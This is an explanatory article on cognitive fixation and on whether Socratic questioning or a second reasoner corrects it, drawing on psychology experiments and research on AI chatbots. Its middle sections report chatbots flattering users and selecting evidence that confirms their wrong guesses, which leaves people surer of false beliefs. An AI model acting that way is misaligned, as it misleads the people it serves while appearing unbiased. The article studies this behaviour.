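# Socratic questioning and cognitive fixation: does a second reasoner correct the errors that a single reflection partner reinforces?

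## What are cognitive fixation and Socratic questioning?

Cognitive fixation is the tendency to keep a wrong assessment or a poor method despite available evidence that should change it. Socratic questioning, named after the Athenian philosopher Socrates, is the practice of asking questions that lead a person to test and revise a belief through their own reasoning, without telling them the answer. It seems like a natural remedy for fixation. People who are stuck on an idea often talk it over with a reflection partner, such as a friend, a colleague or, increasingly, an AI system, but the partner may simply agree. A second reasoner, meaning another person or AI system that assesses the same problem and can object, might do better, though it might also make the same mistake.

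The most useful definition of fixation comes from research on accidents. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, set two conditions. First, the person or team persists in an assessment over time. Second, they had opportunities to revise it, in the form of cues, "available or potentially available", that could have started a revision if someone had noticed them and read them properly.

The second condition separates fixation from ignorance. A doctor who misses a rare drug reaction because she has never heard of it is ignorant. She is fixated if she knows the reaction well but settled on an infection an hour ago and explains away each new sign. A mark of fixation, according to Woods and Cook, is that the right diagnosis seems obvious once somebody points it out, even to the person who missed it.

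In these cases, the first assessment is usually reasonable given the partial information people have early on, but they fail to revise it as the situation changes. This is more likely when early cues point strongly to a plausible wrong answer and later cues point more weakly to the right one. Resolving to keep an open mind is a poor remedy, because a practitioner who reconsiders at every signal may never form a coherent picture. According to Woods and Cook, it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to break a team or an individual out of a fixation. They give no rate for this, so it is best treated as an observation that needs testing.

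### Water jars and chess

The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that a few minutes of arithmetic can produce something like fixation. In one problem, three unmarked jars, A, B and C, hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100). The same formula, B − A − 2C, solves several more problems in a row. In a later problem, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units, and the target is 20. The formula still works (49 − 23 − 2 × 3 = 20), but it is quicker to fill A and pour off enough to fill C (23 − 3 = 20). People who have just practised the long method tend to miss the short one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for an attitude or setting.

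Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied how much practice 81 students received. The students then attempted two test problems that either the long or the short method could solve, one that only the short method could solve, and two more that either method could solve.

| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
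|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both first test problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem where the long method fails | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both last problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Each group had only about thirteen students, so small fluctuations between groups mean little, but the overall trend is clear. Of the 81 students, 79 got both of the first two test problems right, so anyone who checked only their answers would have found almost no errors. The long method was clumsy on those problems but still worked. It gave a wrong answer on the middle problem, which more than half of the students who had done forty practice problems failed. Meeting that problem seems to have led many of the others to abandon the long method. In the group with ten practice problems, use of the short method rose from 0%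 to 60%.

Chess players bring years of practice to a position. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 club-level novices, who had up to three minutes to choose White's best move. In each of the four critical positions, the pieces in one corner suggested a well-known checkmate, but a black defender prevented it and there was a better move elsewhere on the board.

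In one position, the familiar move was still decent but weaker than the best one. Eight experts and eight novices chose it. These sixteen players kept looking at the familiar corner of the board throughout the trial, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. In an earlier experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, which Sheridan and Reingold recount, experts reported that they were searching for other solutions while their eyes stayed on the squares of the first one. A person's sincere report of having reconsidered is therefore weak evidence that they did.

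In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder. No expert played it, most novices avoided it too, and both groups' eyes drifted away from the corner. Sheridan and Reingold suggest a possible explanation: players could see that the familiar idea failed, so they had a reason to search for another, which they lack when the familiar move is decent. The design cannot establish whether this is right. Only one position had a familiar move that was merely weaker, and every player saw that position before the other three, so the difference could be partly due to that particular position or to players growing warier. Still, the water jar results also suggest that people drop a method more easily when it visibly fails than when it works well enough.

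### Testing only where the answer should be yes

In the jar and chess problems, the evidence is in front of the solver, but people often have to gather it themselves. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. He asked them to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

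The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A typical student suspected "goes up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 1, 3, 5. The answer was yes every time, because every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order. Of the 29 students, six got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one announced nothing. Wason calculated the ratio of sets that conflicted with a student's stated reasons to sets that agreed with them. It averaged 1.79 among the six who were right and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more sets before their first announcement, eight on average compared with fewer than four.

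Telling participants they were wrong did not always help. More than half the time, the next set of numbers they proposed after a rejection still fitted the rejected rule. One 19-year-old student first announced that each number is two more than the last, and then that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. When Wason rejected that too, she announced that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third, which is the previous rule in other words. She gave up after 45 minutes.

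Positive testing means checking an idea only on cases where the idea predicts a "yes". It can contribute to fixation but is not the same thing. A student who has made only positive tests has seen no contrary evidence, so it is debatable whether a wrong first announcement counts as fixation. One well-chosen set of numbers would have produced that evidence, so it may just about count as "potentially available". Holding on to a rule after Wason had rejected it is a much clearer case of fixation. Later researchers have had people play the game with AI partners, and some have had language models play it themselves, as in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026).

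For a long time psychologists cited the task as proof of a general "confirmation bias". Klayman and Ha (1987) objected in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that the task cannot support so broad a conclusion. Positive tests cannot expose the error in Wason's game because the students' guess is narrower than the true rule, so every set that fits the guess also fits the rule. If the true rule were "consecutive even numbers", the guess "goes up by two" would be too broad. A positive test such as 1, 3, 5 would then expose the error, while negative tests, meaning sets that do not go up by two, never could.

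A positive test is more likely than a negative test to find an error when the property in question belongs to a minority of cases and the hypothesis picks out a share of about the same size. Let *t* be the share of all cases that have the property. Because the two shares are about equal, the hypothesis wrongly includes about as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included cases are in the group that positive tests draw from, which has size *t*, and the missed cases are in the group that negative tests draw from, which has size 1 − *t*. A positive test is therefore about (1 − *t*)/*t* times as likely as a negative test to find an error, and this ratio is greater than one when *t* is less than one half.

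If 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease and a rule flags 100 patients, 60 of them correctly, examining a flagged patient exposes an error 40% of the time. Examining an unflagged patient does so only about 0.4% of the time, because the 40 missed cases are spread over 9,900 people. Positive testing is clearly the sensible policy here. Wason's game breaks the assumption about size, because roughly one in six sequences of three numbers is increasing, and far fewer go up by exactly two.

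The objection seems right, but it shifts the problem to the fact that people usually cannot tell which arrangement they are in. Klayman and Ha report a variant in which Tweney and colleagues (1980) labelled each set "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying yes or no. The players made even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they did far better, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and tried to confirm each. Having a second hypothesis to test helped them correct their errors, as trying to refute their own hypothesis was supposed to do. Another person can supply that second hypothesis just as well. Somebody who suspects "any increasing numbers" will try 1, 4, 9 to confirm that idea, and a "yes" refutes "goes up by two".

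### Two things called Socratic

A second reasoner can also ask questions. This is usually called "Socratic" questioning, but people use the term loosely. In *How would Socrates debrief?*, a paper on the discussions that follow simulated medical emergencies, Bowker, Younger and Thomson (2026) quote an earlier verdict that the term's use in that setting is "extraordinarily vague". They draw five stances for a questioner from Plato's dialogues and doubt that anyone could recover a single authentic method. The term covers at least two activities that need to be distinguished.

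One is refutation using the respondent's own beliefs, which scholars call by its Greek name, *elenchus*. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro says that the pious is what the gods love. Socrates gets him to agree that the gods quarrel over what is just and good. It follows that some gods love what others hate, so the same act would be both pious and impious. Socrates relies on what Euthyphro already believes and offers no theory of piety, saying he has none. The method shows that the beliefs conflict, but not which of them is false.

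The other activity is guided questioning by someone who knows the answer. The standard example is in the *Meno*, where Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area are. The boy says four feet, and Socrates has him work out that this gives an area of sixteen. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he does not know. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square and asks about the square built on it, and the boy agrees, step by step, that its area is eight.

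Socrates insists that he has taught the boy nothing. That is hard to accept for the last stage, where Socrates draws the decisive line himself and the boy mostly agrees. In the earlier stage, however, the boy discovers by his own counting that his answers are wrong, so the passage contains both activities, one after the other.

In guided questioning, a confident but mistaken questioner can lead a willing respondent to the wrong answer in small steps, and the respondent may feel that they found it themselves. Refutation carries less of this risk, and two people who are equally unsure can practise it on each other. But it works only if the respondent already believes something that conflicts with the error, or can see something that does when asked to look. This is true of fixated people almost by definition, but often not of people who simply lack the relevant knowledge.

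Bowker and colleagues give an example that closely fits fixation. The discussion leader remarks that the whole team accepted a diagnosis of sepsis once someone had suggested it, despite contradictory findings, and asks what made them so certain. The question draws attention to the missed opportunity to revise the diagnosis, but it depends on a questioner who had noticed the findings. Such questioning can also be unpleasant. Meno complains that Socrates has numbed him like a stingray, so that he can no longer answer. Bowker and colleagues count that state as progress, but warn that confusion can also turn into anxiety, which stops people learning.

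### How separate is the second reasoner?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write and work through problems. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people now use them as reflection partners and to check finished work.

The same reasoner, another with the same knowledge, or another with different knowledge can check the work of a person or a model. A person who rereads their own report and a language model that checks its own output are both examples of the first case. The reasoner still has all of its knowledge, but it usually also keeps the train of thought that produced the error. The chess players show how strongly such a train of thought can steer a search that feels open.

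A colleague with the same training, or a new copy of the same model that has not seen the first attempt, has the first reasoner's knowledge without the history that led to the fixation. That should be enough to overcome fixation. Among students who had not practiced with the water jars, 76% took the short route, although they knew no more arithmetic than the others. A second reasoner of this kind should do little to correct errors caused by ignorance, because it has the same gaps in knowledge as the first.

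A specialist from another field, or a model that another company has trained on other data, might catch both kinds of error. How much two such models differ in what they know should be measured rather than assumed. The degrees can also be hard to tell apart in practice. A colleague who reads the first person's reasoning before forming a view of the problem, for example, is probably less useful as a result.

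## Why does an agreeable reflection partner make an error firmer?

A reflection partner can strengthen an error without stating anything false, by choosing what to mention according to what the user already believes. In AI systems this is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. Training is part of the cause, because developers adjust language models towards answers that people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was too sycophantic. The company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025, *Invisible Saboteurs*).

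### Evidence that depends on the user's own guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how such a partner affects a user who reasons perfectly. The user has some degree of belief in each possible hypothesis and tells the partner one of them, chosen with probability equal to her belief in it. The sycophantic partner then offers an example drawn from the cases that fit her hypothesis, whereas an unbiased partner would draw one from the world regardless of what she had said. She does not know this, so she treats the example as independent evidence and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

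Suppose she is playing a number game like Wason's, with only two possible rules. A narrow rule allows 10 sets of three numbers, and a wide rule allows those 10 and 30 more. She gives the narrow rule a probability of 0.6 and tells her partner that rule. If each rule produces all its sets equally often, any one of the 10 shared sets has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/40 under the wide one. Each example from the shared sets therefore multiplies the odds on the narrow rule by four. The odds start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. After three examples they are 1.5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 96, a probability of 96/97, or about 0.99.

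If the wide rule is true, she has become almost certain of a falsehood. The three examples gave her no evidence for either rule, because the partner would have produced them under both. If the examples had been unbiased, each would have had a 3/4 chance of falling outside the narrow rule and refuting it, so the chance of at least one refutation would have been 1 − (1/4)³ = 63/64.

She misjudges where the examples came from. Wason's students chose their own sets, and a "yes" to 8, 10, 12 should not have favoured either rule, since both predict it. When somebody else supplies the set, she can reasonably treat it as typical of the rule, because a wide rule would be unlikely to keep producing sets that also fit a narrow one. That inference is sound if the partner is unbiased, but a sycophantic partner's sets fit the narrow rule because the user guessed it.

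Now take a large group of users who all start at 0.6. After one round:

- 60% name the narrow rule, receive an example that fits it, and rise to 6/7, or about 0.86.
- 10% name the wide rule but happen to receive one of the shared sets, so they also rise to 6/7.
- 30% name the wide rule, receive a set that only the wide rule allows, and fall to 0.

The average is 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6, the same as at the start. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses and for every later round. (A similar theorem holds for language models that debate one another.) If the conversations go on long enough, about 60% of the users become practically certain of the narrow rule and 40% of the wide one, whichever rule is true.

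The result depends on users naming hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, but people may simply name their best guess. All the users here would then name the narrow rule, and a single example would raise each user's belief in it, and therefore the average, to 0.86. So the theorem probably understates the harm when the most popular guess is wrong.

### Random examples against deliberate contradiction

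Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people recruited online, who played a version of Wason's game with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants saw 2, 4, 6, stated a hypothesis, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot then showed them a second set and a third, and after each one they again stated and rated a hypothesis. They never proposed sets themselves, so any bias in the evidence came from the chatbot. Each of five groups received a different version of the chatbot.

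| Version | How the chatbot chose the new sets | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the participant had said | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Sets that broke the participant's hypothesis but fitted the true rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sets, but an instruction to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Sets that fitted both the participant's hypothesis and the true rule | 8.4% |
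| Default | No instruction beyond running the game | 5.9% |

Between the first and last ratings, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one. The default chatbot thus had about the same effect as the one instructed to confirm. The rises may be smaller than in the worked example because confidence started high and had little room to increase. Ratings could not go below zero, so the random group must have started at an average of about 57 or higher.

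Unbiased examples led to discovery about twice as often as deliberate disconfirmation. With roughly a hundred people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It may instead arise because disconfirming examples also depend on what the participant has said. Someone who suspects "goes up by two" and sees 2, 8, 14 can switch to "goes up by equal steps". A random set such as 40, 6, 18 rules out both ideas, and also the assumption that the numbers must increase, which the participant may never have thought to mention.

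Discovery rates in the disconfirming and confirming groups differed by only 5.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Contradiction clearly made people less sure, but the experiment does not establish that it helped them find the answer. Even in the random group, seven in ten failed to find it, and given how far confidence fell, many of them presumably came to doubt their idea without finding a better one.

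Dropout may have inflated the discovery rate for random examples. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, and the people who left may have been the most baffled. But even if 16% of the random group dropped out and all of them would have failed, the rate would still be about 25%, so dropout cannot explain most of the difference. A more important limitation is that nobody played without a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the default chatbot was worse than thinking alone.

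### Does agreement raise certainty, or does challenge lower it?

The number game is abstract, and people have little stake in the answer. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people made their attitudes less extreme and less certain.

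In the third experiment that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others merely validated or disagreed with participants. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain participants' views became, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. This fits the circular-evidence argument well, since that argument attributes the firmer error to the selection of examples rather than to praise. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, the same assumption that misleads the user in the number game.

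Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute in which most human judges had blamed the narrator, then read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or did not. Those who read the supportive response rated the narrator's behaviour as more right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated their own behaviour as more right, by 1.04 points, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

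These effects are large, but the comparison was with an AI that did not take the user's side, so the gap could mean that agreement makes people surer, that its absence makes them less sure, or some of each. Studies with a more neutral comparison suggest that much of the gap comes from challenge making people less sure. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks of conversations about personal matters. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than users of the neutral one. They also did not come to rate themselves more favourably against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found such an effect after brief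 political conversations.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern when 200 people discussed three policy questions with versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between an "objective" version, the default and two sycophantic ones. Confidence fell after 13.9% of conversations with the objective version and 3.6% with the default, although the overall test for differences in these drops across the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. An agreeable partner may prevent drops in confidence more than it raises confidence.

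Agreement can harm a person who is already wrong by leaving the error in place. Bo and colleagues gave 24 students two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a corrective one. On average, the students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Their wrong beliefs about the programs improved with the corrective chatbot but did not change significantly with the sycophantic one, so in this study agreement preserved errors more than it hardened them. The sample is small, and the corrective chatbot had an unusual advantage because a separate model that had seen the solutions gave it a list of each student's misconceptions. A real partner often does not know which of the user's beliefs are wrong.

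### Agreeable partners that still bring information

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the pessimistic view. In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a pool of thirty, which included estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger and choosing investments. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after about three minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot had either ordinary instructions or instructions to be more sycophantic. Most other experiments lack a comparison group without a chatbot.

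The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. People who leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas entrenchment should have moved them further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, their errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations and their confidence rose. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the groups would move apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations favoured the user's leaning and the convergence almost disappeared, but people still did not move significantly further apart than those who had no chatbot.

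The number game suggests how this can happen. Suppose the wide rule is true, and a partner takes examples from the user's narrow hypothesis half the time and from the truth otherwise. Each example then has a 3/8 chance of refuting the narrow rule, and there is a 76% chance that at least one of three examples will refute it. A partner can therefore heavily favour the user's hypothesis and still present an example that refutes it. Conlon and Schwardmann also found more convergence when the chatbot stated more facts and raised more opposing considerations. Higher confidence after talking to an AI is therefore not by itself a sign of a firmer error, because some of it may be justified.

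It is less clear how far this applies to fixation. The participants had only just formed their leanings, on unfamiliar problems. Many probably lacked information that the chatbot could supply and had little invested in their first idea. A doctor who has spent an hour treating the wrong disease has held the first idea for longer and has more invested in it. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved, as in politics or personal conflict.

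They suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, which would explain why people who use AI at least weekly converged more. Discounting may work on average but still fail some people badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated perfectly rational users in conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often a user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Each piece of evidence pointed to the truth only 60% of the time.

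This happened in half of the conversations between an unsuspecting user and a chatbot that always flattered and could invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user that it might be sycophantic each made it rarer, but even both together did not eliminate it. When the user was forewarned, a chatbot that selected among truths did more damage than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. These are simulations, so they do not measure how often real people are misled in this way, but they show that a user can know about the bias, reason correctly and still sometimes end up certain of something false.

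### Why people rate agreement highly

Users mostly rate agreeable partners above ones that correct them, so they may not choose the partners that would protect them from errors. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In Naveed and Fain's study, the objective version ended with 82% correct, compared with 60% for the default, on a test in which a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers. People nevertheless rated the objective version lower on respect, satisfaction and trust.

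Part of an agreeable partner's appeal is emotional. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then asked which they would like to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So some people seem to recognise the trade-off and prefer to feel understood.

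Others do not notice the trade-off. In the study by Bo and colleagues, 71% of the students reported no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated both as about equally helpful and reliable, even though they had made almost no progress with one of them. To someone who holds a wrong belief, a chatbot that agrees seems more accurate than one that corrects them. One student was convinced that a model with only six input features could not be overfitting (learning its training data too closely to work well on new data). When the corrective chatbot said directly that it was, the student ignored this and later marked the chatbot down for reliability.

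Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both how often the chatbot agreed and how warmly it spoke, so their participants may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement. If so, disagreeing more kindly could win back some of the approval. People also seem to want only so much agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain's rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, which was already quite sycophantic.

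### Are newer models less sycophantic?

The evidence is mixed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists earlier sycophancy rates of 58.2%, 63.7% and more than 90%, and warns that the variation may partly reflect differences in what researchers measure. Batista and Griffiths report that in the 2025 test that produced the 58.2% figure, models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

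Comparisons that apply one measure to many models show little general improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including 2026 releases such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend after 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models, found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

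In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as a cat's name, and compared a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") with one that invited agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). In five of six model families, older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?" and newer ones agreed less. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 percentage points across all models. The change in newer models seems limited to a particular phrasing, and a person fixed on an idea may well just state it.

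## Does a second person catch errors that solitary reflection misses?

A partner who agrees with a wrong first idea leaves it in place. Much of the evidence that another person can correct it comes from emergencies, especially in nuclear power plants. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a 1987 synthesis of several studies of simulated and actual plant emergencies. When operators misjudged the state of the plant, the correction came mainly from other crew members who had not taken part in forming the first assessment. Woods and Cook drew on this finding when they remarked that it usually takes a person with a fresh view to break a fixation.

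Some fixated operators jump between many hypotheses without ever considering the right one, some explain away every sign that anything is wrong, and others repeat the same action or recheck the same instruments. Woods and colleagues note that people in this last group often realise they are getting nowhere but still do not change their strategy. Visible failure helped many of the water jar students abandon the long method, but it is evidently not always enough.

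Woods, Roth and Pople, in *Cognitive Environment Simulation*, describe a simulated accident in which a colleague's help was decisive. A tube had burst in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor heats a separate water circuit. Radiation in that second circuit would normally have revealed the leak, but an earlier power failure had disabled the indicator. The operator in charge of the reactor saw its pressure and water level fall and puzzled over this for several minutes before asking the operator responsible for the steam generators whether he saw "anything funny" about them. His colleague realised only then that one of them showed clear evidence of a fault, and the whole crew understood what had happened.

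The second operator had been in the room all along, with the evidence on his side of the control board, but he needed a reason to look at it. The first operator needed that information and could not easily see it himself. Neither had the full explanation before the question was asked.

Having more people present does not guarantee this. During a real accident at the Ginna plant in New York State in 1982, a whole support centre was available to help the control room. For about 90 minutes its staff concentrated mostly on one difficult choice, and they missed other abnormal conditions that needed correcting. They had many pairs of eyes but in effect one focus of attention. Woods and colleagues accordingly suggest bringing in someone with a different background, or having some team members form their assessments separately from the rest. (They also mention appointing a critic, which raises problems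 of its own.)

These studies examine situations close to the ones that matter, but they cannot establish why the fresh view helped. A person who arrives late sees later and perhaps clearer evidence, and may have more knowledge or authority. A record of corrected errors also omits cases in which a newcomer persuaded a crew to abandon a correct assessment. An experiment to separate the effect of a fresh view from these advantages would have to keep the person and the evidence the same and change only whose idea the assessment seemed to be.

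### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

*Why Do Humans Reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) gives a reason to expect that a second person would catch errors a solitary reasoner misses. According to its argumentative theory, reasoning works best when people are trying to convince each other. A speaker can sensibly open with a fairly weak argument, because finding the best one for a particular listener takes effort and the listener's objections will show what needs improving. Listeners have to be more careful, since accepting a bad argument could leave them with a false belief. If the theory is right, people will be lax with their own arguments and strict with those of others.

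If this is right, a person reflecting alone produces reasons for what they already think and accepts them without the strict scrutiny a second person would apply. More reflection may then just produce more reasons for the same view.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested the asymmetry by tricking people into judging their own arguments. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems and asked them to choose among five possible conclusions for each and explain their choice. Participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds.

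On four of the problems, participants saw their own earlier answer, correctly labelled, alongside a different answer with an argument that the researchers had written. On the remaining problem, the researchers swapped the labels, so that participants saw their real answer and explanation presented as a stranger's and the other answer presented as their own. The answer falsely presented as their own was the valid one if they had originally been wrong, and the most common wrong one if they had been right.

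In a second experiment, 174 participants also gave a quick intuitive answer before writing their argument, so the researchers could see whether writing it led people to correct themselves.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Unaware participants in the analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
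| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% | 43% |
| Correct before judging the "stranger's" argument | 41% | 43% |
| Correct afterwards | 62% | 64% |

The overall rejection rates are hard to interpret because participants believed that the opposing answer was their own, and people tend to stick with answers they think are theirs. That alone would lead them to reject many arguments, good or bad, and around four in ten did reject their own valid argument. The rejection rate was about 25 percentage points higher for invalid arguments than for valid ones, and this gap is more informative because a general reluctance to change one's mind would not produce it.

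In the second experiment, the same unaware participants had shown no such selectivity while justifying their own intuitive answers to this problem. They had changed 20% of their invalid answers and 24% of their valid ones. A few minutes later, when they thought the arguments were someone else's, they rejected bad ones considerably more often than good ones. They had the same knowledge at both stages, so they must have been able to see at least some of the flaws when they wrote the arguments.

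The strictness also led some people to abandon valid answers. Across the two experiments, 76 people switched from an invalid answer to a valid one, while 34 did the reverse. The net effect was positive, but a second reasoner who behaved like this would also talk some people out of correct answers.

About half the participants said they had noticed the swap. The researchers had to exclude them from these results, since people who recognise their own argument are not judging it as a stranger's, but this left an unrepresentative group. People who had been right were more likely to notice. In the first experiment, 64% of them did, compared with 41% of those who had been wrong. Those who noticed may also have held their views more firmly or thought about them more carefully. If all of them would have stood by their own arguments, the overall rejection rate would fall to roughly a quarter in the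 first experiment and three in ten in the second.

The exclusions may have been too broad. When the researchers asked which problem they had altered, only 32% of the people who claimed to have noticed could identify it in the first experiment, and 40% in the second. Some of the others may have said yes only because the question described the trick. Excluding everyone who said yes supports the claim that the remaining participants were unaware, but it does not make them representative.

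The two stages also differed in more than the apparent author. While participants justified their intuitive answers, they saw no particular rival answer. When they judged the "stranger's" argument, they had a rival answer that they believed was their own, and one of the two answers was always valid. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing the valid answer singled out. The experiment also didn't test cases where both people are wrong, which is when a second reasoner is least likely to help.

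To explain the asymmetry, Trouche and colleagues draw on earlier research on how belief affects judgements of logic. They propose that people examine an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. People are lax with their own arguments because they nearly always agree with their own conclusions. A second person who has already accepted the diagnosis will probably be lax too, so to catch the error, the second reasoner needs to disagree with the diagnosis or at least be undecided.

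### From individuals to groups

The swapped-argument experiment involved no conversation, but research on the selection task, a logic puzzle that Wason also invented, shows what conversation can add. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose the cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other".

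The right choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone. The 4 is useless because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. It is tempting because it fits the rule, and the 7 is easy to overlook even though it could refute the rule.

Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave a version of this task to 143 undergraduates. The right cards were chosen by 9% of those who worked alone and 75% of the groups of five or six that discussed the problem and tried to agree.

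Groups are more likely than individuals to include somebody who knows the answer, but this explains only part of their improvement. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the task, the chance that at least one of five will solve it is 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38%. For six students it is 43%. Even if every group had adopted the right answer whenever one member brought it, only about four groups in ten would have succeeded. The rest of the improvement must have come from the discussion, in which one member might see that the 4 is irrelevant and another that the 7 matters.

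That calculation is sensitive to the individual success rate, which comes from only 32 students. If the true rate were 20%, about 67% of groups of five and 74% of groups of six would contain a solver, which would nearly account for the groups' 75% success rate. But a rate of around 10% is typical for abstract versions of the task, so the observed rate is probably not far off. The 75% figure is also based on only 20 groups. Later experiments by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) and by Augustinova (2008) also found that groups did better than individuals on the task, so the general advantage is more certain than its exact size.

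The result is more impressive because most people get this puzzle wrong, so groups that just voted would nearly always have failed. Pressure to conform would also have favoured the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues also cite research on other puzzles with tempting wrong answers, in which people who heard an argument for the right answer tended to accept it. One of those studies is *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014), whose title states its conclusion.

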